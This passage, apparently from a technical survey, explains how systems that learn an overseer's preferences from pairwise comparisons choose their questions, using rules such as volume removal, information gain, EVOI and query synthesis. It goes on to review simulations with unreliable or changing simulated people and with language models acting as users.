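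Golovin and colleagues ran a simulation in which the task was to find out which of four economic theories described a person's attitude to risk, by asking which of two lotteries the person preferred. When the answers were noisy, uncertainty sampling and generalized binary search both did significantly worse than choosing questions at random.

### Volume removal

*Volume removal*, a popular rule in robotics, looks at how much probability an answer takes away. In a Bayesian update, the new probabilities add up to less than 1 until the system rescales them, and the shortfall is the volume removed. For a binary question its expected value is

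$$1 - \bar p^{\,2} - (1-\bar p)^2$$

The expected fraction of volume removed is largest, at one half, when $\bar p$ is 50%. It depends only on $\bar p$ and falls steadily as $\bar p$ moves away from 50% in either direction, so for binary questions volume removal ranks questions in the same order as uncertainty sampling.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a choice between two identical options is always a best possible question under the volume removal rule. Every hypothesis predicts each answer with 50% probability, so either answer removes half the probability of every hypothesis. Rescaling then doubles what remains and restores the old posterior exactly, so the answer provides no information.

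Volume removal has nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization. The search usually stops at a local optimum instead of the best question, and the question it finds there may be informative.

If the overseer can also answer "about equal", identical options no longer maximize the expected volume removed, but they can still score higher than an informative question. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues tested, their model predicts that the overseer would say "about equal" to identical options 46% of the time and choose each option 27% of the time, which gives an expected volume removed of 0.64. A question that splits the hypotheses into two equal halves, each of which predicts a different answer with certainty, scores only 0.5.

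### Information gain

*Information gain* is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior. Houlsby and colleagues call the rule that maximizes it *Bayesian active learning by disagreement*, or BALD. There are two equivalent ways to write it:

$$H(h) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H(h \mid q, a) \;=\; H(\bar p) - \sum_h P(h)\,H(p_h)$$

The left side is the definition, which is the current uncertainty about the hypothesis minus the uncertainty expected after the answer. The right side is the entropy that uncertainty sampling uses minus the entropy that would remain if the system already knew the overseer's preferences. This difference is the part of the answer's unpredictability that comes from not knowing the preferences.

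| | Green or blue plate | Curry or omelette |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the first option if the overseer loves spice | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of the first option if the overseer hates spice | 50% | 5% |
| Entropy of the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the answer once the preferences are known | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

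Two identical options are therefore the worst possible question under information gain. No question can score below zero.

The right side also takes much less computation, because the system needs only the current posterior and the predictions $p_h$. To compute the left side, the system has to work out a new posterior for every candidate question and every possible answer. Bıyık and colleagues used a list of 500,000 candidate comparisons in their simulations, which would mean a million posteriors per question asked.

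Houlsby and colleagues extended the rule to cases where the value of an option can be almost any smooth function of its features. They represent the unknown function by a *Gaussian process*, under which the difference in value between two options has a normal distribution with some mean and some variance *v*. If the mean is zero, so that the system has no idea which option the overseer prefers, their approximation reduces to

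$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{C^2}{v + C^2}}, \quad C^2 = \frac{\pi \ln 2}{2} \approx 1.09$$

where the overseer's noise has a variance of 1. With *v* = 0.1, the system is fairly sure that the options are about equally good, and the question yields 0.04 bits. With *v* = 9, one option is probably much better but the system doesn't know which, and the question yields 0.67 bits.

The choice of question depends on how much noise is assumed in the answer. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which personalizes vibration patterns, accounts for the user's confidence in each answer. That confidence is unavailable before the user answers, so the system chooses questions using a fixed, typical noise level.

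### Disagreement within an ensemble

Information gain requires samples from the posterior. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) treats this as the difficulty for reward functions represented by neural networks, whose parameters are too numerous for an exact posterior. A common shortcut is to train several networks on the same answers, starting from different random settings, and ask the question on which they disagree most. A simple measure of disagreement among *M* networks is the variance of their predictions:

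$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The plates score zero and the curry scores 0.2, so this rule avoids the main mistake of uncertainty sampling. Counting votes is cruder, because two networks that predict 51% and 49% vote for different options but hardly disagree. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used BALD to choose galaxy images for people to label, describes a question as informative when models disagree about it *confidently*.

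Questions with the same variance can differ in information gain. Two networks that predict 40% and 60% have the same variance as two that predict 1% and 21%, but the information gain is 0.03 bits in the first case and 0.09 in the second. A more serious problem is that the networks have all learned from the same answers. If they share a mistake, their predictions agree and the system doesn't ask about it.

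### Questions that the overseer can answer

Bıyık and colleagues argue that choosing questions by information gain also makes them easier to answer. In their example, a robot needs to know how fast to reach for a plate. It treats speeds from 0 to 10 meters per second as equally likely, so the most even split comes from asking whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. Hardly anyone could tell these apart, so the answer would be nearly random and the robot would learn almost nothing from it.

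In the right-hand form of information gain, the first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the second is the person's. The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence, whichever hypothesis is true. Bıyık and colleagues stress that they didn't have to add a bonus for easy questions, because hard questions get noisy answers, which carry less information.

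Simulated users made fewer mistakes on these questions than on questions chosen by volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than on random ones. People in the user study also found these questions easier than the ones chosen by volume removal.

"Easy" here means easy according to the response model, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as that model. Under Bradley-Terry, a question is hard only when the two options have similar values. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes another kind of difficulty, in which two things a person cares about deeply conflict. Someone choosing between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers may be unable to decide for this reason, yet a model that combines everything into one number per option could predict a confident answer. In the paper's simulations,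 letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions, because the report is evidence about how their priorities compare.

### Costs and when to stop

Each question takes time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost *c*(*q*) from the information gain and ask the question with the highest net score. The cost can reflect how long the person needs to answer, how many similar questions they have already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. In one test, the cost was lower when the two options differed mainly in a single feature. The system stops when

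$$\max_q \left[\text{information gain}(q) - c(q)\right] < 0$$

To weigh a question's information gain, measured in bits, against the effort of answering it, someone has to decide how much effort one bit justifies. Bıyık and colleagues set this amount by simulating 100 users and finding the point at which more questions stopped improving the estimate.

They also present a proof that stopping at this point is optimal. The proof uses the fact that, on average, earlier answers can only reduce what a given later question will reveal. That holds if the later questions are fixed in advance, but an adaptive system can choose its second question based on the first answer.

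Suppose an overseer drinks only tea or only coffee, with equal probability. The assistant can ask which one they drink, "green or black tea?", or "espresso or filter coffee?" The overseer answers the first question wrongly 11% of the time. A tea drinker answers the tea question without error and the coffee question at random, and a coffee drinker does the reverse. Each question has an information gain of 0.5 bits at the start. If a question must yield at least 0.6 bits to justify asking it, the assistant stops at once under the stopping rule. But if it first asks which drink they prefer, the matching follow-up question yields 0.89 bits. Together the two questions yield 1.39 bits, more than the 1.2 needed to justify asking both. The stopping rule can therefore stop too early, though it is still a sensible approximation for an adaptive system.

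### Expected value of information

Information can be useless. If the seats on a train can't be reserved, asking whether the overseer likes a window or an aisle seat may yield a full bit and change nothing. The *expected value of information* (EVOI), which the assistant of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues weighs against the user's time, counts only the expected improvement in what the system does:

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[V(x) \mid q, a] \;-\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[V(x)]$$

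Here *x* is an action and *V*(*x*) is its value to the overseer.

In the earlier train example, the fast train saves two hours for an extra £30 and an hour is worth £15 on average, so both trains look equally good before the assistant asks. Whichever train the overseer picks in a comparison, the posterior makes that train better by about £10 on average. If the assistant would otherwise choose the slow train, it gains about £10 when the overseer picks the fast one and nothing when they pick the slow one. The two answers are equally likely, so asking is worth about £5. Unlike information gain, this measure needs no exchange rate between bits and effort.

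The drawback is that the system has to find the best action for every possible answer to every candidate question, which takes a lot of computation when each action is a long plan. Houlsby and colleagues add that designers often don't know in advance which decisions the learned preferences will be used for. Designers can use information gain without knowing this.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses EVOI to decide both what a robot should ask and when. During a task, the robot considers pairs of possible next actions and computes the EVOI of asking the person to choose between them. It asks the question with the highest EVOI if that value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise continues the task. The designers set the threshold to get roughly the number of questions they want. In a driving simulation with simulated answers, the method scored higher,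 with fewer questions, than asking at random or whenever the robot was uncertain.

EVOI undervalues questions when changing the action would take more than one answer. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the overseer wants the slow train, and the overseer answers wrongly 15% of the time. One answer in favor of the fast train would lower the 90% to 61%, and the assistant would still book the slow one, so the EVOI of a single question is zero and the assistant never asks. If it asked twice and switched only when both answers favored the fast train, it would book the right one 95% of the time instead of 90%, as long as the errors were independent. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) explains that standard guarantees for one-step choice don't apply to the value of information because of this need for several observations. Information gain avoids this problem because the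 first answer provides 0.15 bits on average. In the lottery simulation, one-step value of information did worse than random selection, while information gain did better.

### Learning only what affects behavior

A system can also learn the preferences only as precisely as its future behavior requires, which is a middle course between reducing all uncertainty and improving one decision. Suppose the assistant that wanted to learn a spending limit between £1 and £1,024 will never need to spend more than £500. All limits from £500 up, which make up 51% of the hypotheses, then lead to the same behavior. If the overseer answers yes to "May I spend £500?", the assistant needs no more questions about the limit. A system that maximizes information gain would start with £513 instead and, after a yes, ask nine more questions whose answers it will never use.

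Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, build this into the selection rule. The designer supplies a function $f(h, h')$ that measures how similarly two reward functions behave, and the system picks the question that maximizes

$$\sum_a P(a \mid q) \sum_{h,h'} P(h \mid q,a)\,P(h' \mid q,a)\,f(h,h')$$

The formula measures how similar two hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior after the answer would be, on average. Once all the likely hypotheses lead to the same behavior, the system gains nothing more by asking questions. If *f* is 1 when two hypotheses call for the same decision and 0 otherwise, the formula becomes the one Golovin and colleagues used in their fastest algorithm. In the lottery simulation, that algorithm beat information gain when the parameters of each theory were known and did slightly worse when they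 weren't.

The choice of *f* matters most when a system learns in one setting and acts in another. Ellis and colleagues trained a reward function on comparisons between the movements of one simulated robot arm, then tested it on a different arm. In another test, the system used a Reddit forum about pet health to learn what makes a good comment, then judged comments in a philosophy forum. Their rule outperformed information gain in both tests. Simulated users gave all the answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward function.

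An older rule, which Ellis and colleagues credit to Wilde and colleagues, looks for the most costly possible mix-up. For two hypotheses *A* and *B*, let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the best behavior under each. The system chooses the pair of hypotheses that maximizes

$$P(A)\,P(B)\,\left[R_A(x_A) - R_A(x_B) + R_B(x_B) - R_B(x_A)\right]$$

and asks the overseer to choose between $x_A$ and $x_B$. The expression in brackets is the total loss from acting on *B* when *A* is true and on *A* when *B* is true. This finds the best behavior faster than information gain does, but the system must be able to compute the best behavior for any reward function, which is often the hardest part of the problem.

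Several methods still choose questions by information gain but focus on a narrower target. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that BALD can reduce uncertainty about parameters that hardly affect the predictions needed, because it ignores where those predictions will be used. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies the idea to medicine. Clinicians compare pairs of outcomes, such as two combinations of benefits and side effects, and the system picks the comparison that is most informative about the treatment effect in the patients of interest, rather than about every detail of the clinicians' preferences. Merker and colleagues get a similar effect through the response model. Their robot can direct the person's attention to particular features, and the model assumes that these features influence the answer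 more. Choosing by information gain then favors comparisons between movements that differ in the features the robot still needs to learn about.

### Fixed pools and composed questions

The rules above choose from a list of candidates. This works for products in a shop or existing chatbot responses, but scoring every pair is slow, and the best question may not be on the list. In *query synthesis*, the system instead creates the two options itself.

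A system that composes its own options must decide how far apart they should be. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison is more informative when the options are further apart. In the train example, the comparison had an information gain of 0.32 bits. If the assistant made up a longer journey on which the fast train saved four hours for an extra £60, all the differences in value would double and the gain would rise to 0.58 bits. Maximizing information gain under this model would therefore lead the assistant to ask about absurdly long journeys.

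Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people become less reliable when options are too different, because they lose a common basis for comparison. They represent the overseer's ideal option as a point *w*, and assume that the overseer prefers whichever option is closer to it. The uncertainty about each distance grows with the distance itself. The probability of choosing option *x* over option *y* is then

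$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert w-y\rVert^2 - \lVert w-x\rVert^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\lVert w-y\rVert^4 + \lVert w-x\rVert^4}}\right)$$

where Φ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function and $\sigma_0$ sets the amount of noise.

Suppose the assistant's best estimate of the overseer's ideal room temperature is 20°C, but the true ideal is 21°C. The table gives the chance that the overseer picks the warmer option, which is the right answer in each case. The constant-noise model uses the same squared distances without the square root in the denominator.

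| Options | Constant noise (logistic, factor 0.1) | Noise that grows with distance (logistic, σ₀ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9°C or 20.1°C | 51% | 63% |
| 18°C or 22°C | 69% | 85% |
| 5°C or 35°C | 99.8% | 59% |

The best question asks the overseer to compare a freezing room with a sweltering one if the noise in their answers is constant, but if the noise grows with distance from their ideal temperature, both rooms are so far from it that the overseer can barely say which is worse.

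Nadagouda and colleagues derive three properties of the best question under their model. The current estimate should lie halfway between the two options, so that both answers are equally likely. The options should differ in the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain. They should also be a moderate distance apart, which the system finds by a numerical search. According to their formula, if the true ideal is a distance *s* from the estimate, the answer is most reliable when each option is also a distance *s* from the estimate. The exact value of *s* is unknown, but its typical size is known, so the options should be roughly twice that distance apart and move closer together as the estimate improves.

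This finding follows from the assumed response model. Nadagouda and colleagues didn't measure how reliably people choose between options at different distances. Their experiments used synthetic data, existing ratings of text summaries and a simulated robot. When used to tune the robot's controller, composed questions led to smaller tracking errors than random ones, and did as well as or better than the best questions from a pool.

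A composed question can't always be asked, because the ideal pair of summaries may be two points in an abstract space with no text at either. Replacing each point with the nearest real summary can produce a pair that is too close together or differs in the wrong direction. Nadagouda and colleagues instead use the ideal pair to filter the available pairs, then compute the information gain only for those that pass. On the summaries, this predicted preferences about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time.

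### Looking one step ahead

All these rules are *greedy*, meaning that they pick the question that looks best now and ignore what the system could ask afterwards. They do this because planning ahead takes much more computation. With 100 possible questions, planning three steps means considering 100 first questions, two answers to each, about 100 second questions after each answer, and so on, for a total of roughly four million combinations.

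Greedy choice is provably close to the best plan when the problem is *adaptive submodular*, meaning that the expected benefit of a question can only shrink with more answers. *Adaptive Submodularity* shows that many guarantees for ordinary greedy selection then carry over to questions chosen one at a time. Generalized binary search has this property when answers contain no errors, but information gain with noisy answers doesn't. In the tea and coffee example, the question about tea becomes more valuable once the assistant has reason to think that the overseer drinks tea.

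In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed a guarantee for greedy information gain. The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), withdrew the claim, and *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) explains that the guarantee applies only if the system chooses all its questions before it receives any answers. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but it covers only the volume removed before rescaling, and a system could satisfy it by asking about identical options forever.

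Golovin and colleagues constructed a case where looking only one step ahead takes far more questions than necessary. In a version of it, the overseer trusts one of 1,024 suppliers, and the assistant can ask whether that supplier is in a given half of the list. The overseer answers with an unlabeled tick box, which half of people tick for yes and half for no. A tick gives no information about the supplier until the assistant knows how the overseer uses the box. The assistant can find this out with one extra question, but that answer alone gives no information about the supplier either. The assistant can also ask about one supplier at a time, with clearly labeled buttons. If it always picks the question that immediately gives the most information about the supplier, it goes through the list one by one and needs more than 500 questions on average. The best plan needs 11 questions, one to learn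 how the overseer uses the box and ten to halve the list until one supplier is left.

The failure comes from seeking information only about what matters. Choosing questions by information gain about everything unknown, including how the overseer uses the tick box, would also need just 11 questions, because each useful question would then count as a full bit. It is therefore hard to ignore irrelevant uncertainty without also ignoring something that seems irrelevant but is needed to learn the rest. Golovin and colleagues resolve this by scoring questions differently. They take every pair of hypotheses that call for different decisions and weight it by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. They then ask the question expected to eliminate the most weight, where a pair is eliminated once an answer rules out either hypothesis. This score is adaptive submodular, and the method needs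 on average at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as many questions as the best plan, where $p_{\min}$ is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis.

Myers and colleagues' robot makes two short-sighted assumptions when it estimates the value of an action. It assumes that it will know the person's true preferences from the next step on, which makes the estimate too high, and that it will never ask another question, which makes the estimate too low. Myers and colleagues argue that these errors partly cancel out, because the robot is likely to ask again in the situations where the first assumption is too optimistic.

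## Simulated people whose answers break the assumptions

In a simulation, researchers choose the overseer's preferences, so they can measure exactly how well a system recovers them. They can also break one assumption while keeping the others, which is nearly impossible with real people. Keswani and colleagues did this to test whether active selection still outperforms random selection when the overseer's behavior violates the system's assumptions.

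### The design

Each simulated overseer compared pairs of cases, such as two patients who need a kidney. A case had between 3 and 15 features, each with a value from 1 to 10. The overseer had a random weight between −1 and 1 for each feature and chose the case with the higher weighted sum. The system asked the overseer to make between 5 and 50 comparisons. Keswani and colleagues measured how often the system correctly predicted the overseer's choice in 1,000 new comparisons. They repeated every setting with 50 overseers.

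Random selection drew each pair by chance. The two active methods chose from 1,000 candidate pairs, drawn anew before every question. The boundary method took the pair on which its current estimate was closest to indifference, and the Bayesian method took the pair with the highest information gain (BALD). All three methods then fitted the same kind of model, a list of weights, to the answers, so any difference in accuracy came from the choice of questions.

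When the overseers met every assumption, both active methods beat random selection in all cases.

### Preferences that change midway

In one set of simulations, the overseers' weights changed after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some overseers then considered only the feature that had mattered most to them, or only one feature picked at random. Others started with a single feature and later considered all of them. The most drastic change replaced all the weights with new random ones.

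With five features, the Bayesian method usually regained its lead over random selection. This took at most 10 more comparisons if overseers started using only their most important feature after 10 comparisons, and up to 20 more if they replaced all their weights. The boundary method recovered more slowly. With ten features, if overseers switched to a single feature after 20 or 30 comparisons, neither active method regained its lead by the fiftieth comparison, and random selection was sometimes more accurate than both. Replacing all the weights had a similar effect. Milder changes had much less effect. When overseers kept their four most important features instead of one, both active methods recovered and stayed ahead in every setting.

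Keswani and colleagues attribute the slow recovery to the active methods' dependence on earlier answers. In the search for a spending limit, for example, an assistant that has found a limit of £50 will have asked its latest questions about amounts just above and just below £50. If the overseer then raises the limit to £300, about half of those recent answers become wrong, because the overseer would now say yes to the amounts just above £50. If the assistant had asked about random amounts up to £1,024, only about a quarter of its answers would have become wrong, namely those about amounts from £51 to £300.

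The old answers also keep the assistant asking about amounts near £50. If it has recorded five noes to £51, it needs five yeses to cancel them out. An assistant that picks questions at random soon asks about £200 or £400. A late change is worse than an early one because more of the answers are out of date and fewer questions remain.

A system could ignore the first few answers or give recent answers more weight, as Keswani and colleagues suggest. But if the overseer's preferences were stable from the start, this throws away good evidence. The designer would need to know beforehand whether preferences are likely to change, and roughly when they settle.

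### Preferences outside the hypothesis class

In another set of simulations, the system still searched for a list of weights, but the overseers decided differently. Some used a decision tree, a series of if-then rules. Such an overseer might favor patients over 50 but not care about their exact age. Others let features interact, for example by giving more weight to a patient's dependents if the patient was young. A third group considered features that weren't available to the system.

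When the mismatch was large, active selection mostly did about as well as random selection. For overseers who answered using decision trees, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead after 30 comparisons if there were many features, but with few features both active methods did about as well as random selection or worse. Both could still beat random selection when there were few interactions relative to the number of features. As the number of hidden features increased, all the methods became less accurate and the gap between them shrank. Even perfectly chosen questions could only have found the best list of weights, which still predicted many choices wrongly.

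Informative questions can also make a wrong model worse. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) simulated this in a simpler problem, where a learner had to predict a number and the true relationship was more complicated than its model allowed. The learner chose points by balancing how informative each one was against how well the chosen points represented the whole range. When it put much more weight on informativeness, it did worse than with random points. If a learner fits a straight line, the most informative points are at the two ends of the range, because they determine the slope most precisely. But if the true relationship is a curve, a line fitted to the ends can be far off in the middle, where most of the cases may be.

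The response model can be wrong even if the preferences fit the hypothesis class. Flanigan and Si simulated people who followed the Bradley-Terry model on clear choices but settled hard ones in some other way. A choice was hard if the person's priorities conflicted or if none strongly favored either option. The system chose its questions by information gain and assumed Bradley-Terry throughout. It then used the learned weights to choose one of five candidates, each described by five features. The table shows how much worse its choices were than the best candidate, as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates.

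| How the person settles a hard choice | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that favors one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, even though the errors in the learned weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, because many different sets of weights pick the same candidate in an ordinary case. The worst-case figures matter more if the system makes decisions about individuals, such as who receives a kidney. Two of the three habits also biased the weights systematically. In 38 of 40 runs, people who followed their top priority appeared to care about it even more than they actually did. People who favored candidates like themselves pulled the weights towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs.

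Flanigan and Si also let simulated people say they were undecided. With a moderate amount of indecision, a system that learned from these reports had a total error in the weights of 0.014 after 100 questions, out of a maximum of 2. A system that discarded the undecided answers had an error of 0.34. Even when people made every forced choice exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts, the error was 0.16. The simulated people reported indecision honestly, apart from some noise, but Flanigan and Si point out that real people might overuse the option to avoid the effort of deciding.

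Earlier work tried to measure more generally how much a wrong model of the person harms learning, mostly for robots that learn from behavior rather than answers. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated several kinds of irrational behavior. A robot that always assumed Boltzmann rationality, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, learned much less well than a robot with the right model. The wrong assumption affected learning far more than the kind of irrationality did. In one example, a shortsighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't see a larger one further away, and the robot concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

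The robot can also be wrong about which options the person considered. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages and buys the one with flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot learns roughly the opposite of the true preferences.

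Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small biases in behavior can cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward function if an adversary designs them. They also identified conditions they consider reasonable under which the error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving that model improves the learned reward function.

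### Noise in the answers and noise in the weights

Keswani and colleagues found that the effect of noise depends on where it enters. With *response noise*, the overseer's weights are fixed, but something disturbs the answer after the overseer has compared the two values. With weights θ and feature differences *q* as before, the overseer chooses the first option when

$$\theta^\top q + \varepsilon > 0, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

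With *preference noise*, the overseer draws new weights θ before each question and answers according to them. The weights come from a normal distribution around the long-run average θ\*, with variance σ²/*d* for each of the *d* weights.

The Bayesian method beat random selection even under strong response noise, although at σ = 2 it needed about 20 comparisons to do so. The boundary method beat random selection only when the noise was weak. Under preference noise, both active methods did about as well as random selection at almost every noise level, and above σ = 1 all three learned the preferences poorly.

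A system can reduce the effect of response noise by asking about options that are further apart, but this doesn't help with preference noise. Suppose two patients differ in only one of five features, the overseer's usual weight for it is 0.5, and σ is 2. Under response noise, the overseer picks the wrong patient 40% of the time if the feature differs by 1, but only 1% of the time if it differs by 9. Under preference noise, the overseer picks the wrong patient 29% of the time in both cases, because a larger difference magnifies the disturbance to the weight as much as the weight itself.

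The same arithmetic may explain the results for the two active methods. Information gain favors pairs that differ greatly in features whose weights are uncertain. This makes the answers more reliable under response noise but not under preference noise. The boundary method selects pairs that are nearly equal in value, which response noise affects most.

People might also become more consistent with practice. When Keswani and colleagues made σ shrink with the square root of the number of questions, the active methods did much better than random selection under response noise. Under preference noise, the active methods still outperformed random selection only if the noise was small.

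### Simulated teachers with particular faults

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, defined six simulated teachers for testing robots that learn from comparisons between short clips of their own behavior:

- one who always picks the better clip
- one who follows Bradley-Terry
- one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is
- one who skips a question if neither clip shows anything good
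- one who answers "equal" when the clips are about equally good
- one who pays more attention to the end of a clip than to the beginning

Skipping questions or answering "equal" did little harm, and on a difficult task with a four-legged robot it led to better results than always picking the better clip. Wrong answers often led to poor performance. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 20% loss of performance for one leading algorithm when 10% of the answers were wrong.

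Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing questions on the four-legged robot. Asking about the most uncertain pairs worked better than choosing pairs at random, but choosing a varied set of pairs didn't. The teacher who could answer "equal" did so more often for the uncertain pairs, yet the robot still learned more. They add that the effects of such design choices varied with the task.

Random mistakes are relatively easy to filter out because they stand out against the other answers. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated teachers whose mistakes depended on the clips. Some teachers confused clips that looked alike, and others answered wrongly when the robot's current reward function rated both clips about the same. Between 10% and 40% of the answers were wrong. In some of these settings, the performance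 of a leading method that filters out suspicious answers dropped significantly, and in most of them a method without any filter did better. With one walking robot, however, mistakes linked to large differences in the forces at the joints were easier to detect than random ones.

Mistakes on close pairs are especially bad for active selection. If a teacher answers wrongly on the 20% of pairs that the system rates closest, random selection gets 20% wrong answers, while a boundary method that asks only about those pairs gets only wrong answers. This is worse than under Bradley-Terry, where answers on close pairs are wrong at most half the time.

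Xie and colleagues' system avoids relying too much on any one answer by collecting answers in batches and assuming that at most a certain share of each batch is wrong. If a batch has 20 answers and the assumed share is 10%, a reward function can contradict two of them and remain in the hypothesis class. In simulated robot tasks, the system did at least about as well as leading methods when all the answers were correct, and clearly better than an existing method when many were wrong. However, the system asks about pairs that its remaining reward functions rank differently, so if the teacher's mistakes are concentrated on those pairs, a batch may contain more errors than the system allows for.

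### Choosing whom to ask

If several people share the same preferences but differ in how reliably they answer, a system can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) isolated the choice of whom to ask by drawing the questions at random and giving the system each person's reliability.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) simulated a system that recommends conferences to a student. At each step, the system could recommend a conference or ask one of three professors which of two types of paper is more relevant. The professors followed the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in value multiplied by a reliability β of 0, 0.01 or 50. Answers are random at β = 0 and almost always right at β = 50. A system that chose which professor to ask learned the values more accurately and made better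 recommendations than one that was assigned a professor at random. The system with randomly assigned professors usually failed to find the best conference.

Freedman and colleagues point out that a less reliable teacher is sometimes more informative. Suppose a benchmark paper is worth 5 to the student, a theory paper 1 and an application paper either 6 or 8. One conference has 80% applications and 20% theory, and another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks. The student should choose the first if an application paper is worth 8 and the second if it is worth 6. A perfectly reliable professor prefers applications to benchmarks in both cases, so the answer doesn't help the student choose. A professor with β = 0.5 prefers applications 82% of the time if they are worth 8 but only 62% of the time if they are worth 6, so repeated answers would show which value is right.

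This can hardly explain the experiment's result, though. At β = 0.01, the two percentages are 50.75% and 50.25%. Their difference would equal one standard error after about 10,000 answers, but each run had only 1,000 steps. The system probably benefited mostly from asking the reliable professor instead of the other two.

In practice, a system may not know how reliable its teachers are. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had four simulated trainers judge whether an agent's actions were right or wrong. The trainers were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the system estimated these rates as it went along. Once it knows the rates, it can weigh the answers accordingly. If the best trainer calls an action wrong and the other three call it right, a majority vote approves the action. But starting from even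 odds, the correct calculation is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.29$$

so the probability that the action is right is only 22%. The approval of the worst trainer counts against the action, because that trainer is wrong more often than not.

Erskine and colleagues first tested the estimation of reliability separately. A system that always assumed 80% reliability did poorly when the true figure was 60%, 40% or 20%, while one that estimated reliability did well throughout. When the true figure was 80%, assuming it worked better than estimating it.

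They then compared asking about the most uncertain actions with asking about random ones. One test used a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, in which the agent had to give the right amount of insulin at the right time. The table shows the share of training time in which the simulated patients' blood glucose was in the target range.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Random questions | Most uncertain actions |
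|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

For all three patients, feedback mattered more than the choice of questions. In simple games, active selection helped most when there were few ways to succeed. In a taxi game with many good routes, it was barely better than random selection. Erskine and colleagues suggest that the agent may be uncertain there because several actions are equally good, so the answer makes little difference. The agent in these tests also received a reward from its environment, so it never depended on the trainers alone.

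### Error rates chosen by the designer

Simulations can show which violations would matter, but not how often people commit them, because the researchers choose the size of each violation. Keswani and colleagues drew on moral psychology, including surveys about kidney allocation, to decide which assumptions to break. They then varied when the simulated person changed their mind, how many hidden features the person used and how noisy the answers were. Like Lee and colleagues, they mostly broke one assumption at a time, but a real overseer might change their mind, use a hidden feature and make careless mistakes in the same session.

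The results suggest that repeating a question about two very different options to real people could help distinguish response noise from preference noise. If the overseer's answers become steadier as the options get further apart, response noise is the better description, and information gain should still be useful. If the answers vary just as much however far apart the options are, the weights themselves are probably changing, and active selection may be no better than asking at random.

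## Tests in which a language model answers instead of a person

The simulated people described so far mostly compared lists of numbers, because a formula had to produce their answers. A language model can answer questions in words, such as "Do you have dry hair?", and can answer thousands of them at little cost. Researchers have used language models to test systems that write their own yes-no questions, and to label pairs of responses for training another language model, which is usually done by paid human raters.

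### Writing questions and choosing among them

A language model prompted to find out what a user wants tends to ask relevant questions, but not the ones that narrow down the possibilities fastest. Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write the questions but used a calculation to choose which ones to ask. Their test had 150 lists of ten similar products, such as phone cases or HDMI cables, and the user wanted one product from each list.

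In each round, GPT-4 proposed eight yes-no questions. It also judged whether a given answer would fit each product's description, and the program recorded the judgment as 1 or 0. The program then asked the question with the highest information gain, which, with predictions of only 1 or 0, is roughly the one that splits the remaining products most evenly. A second copy of GPT-4 played the user, and its instructions named the wanted product.

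In one baseline, GPT-4 played a seller who asks questions. In the other, GPT-4 reasoned about which question would be best before asking it. From the second question on, the calculation led to the right product more often than either baseline, and its results after three questions were better than theirs after four. Three yes-no answers have only eight possible combinations, so even perfect questions would find the right one of ten products at most 80% of the time after three questions, and there was little left to learn by the fourth.

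### BED-LLM

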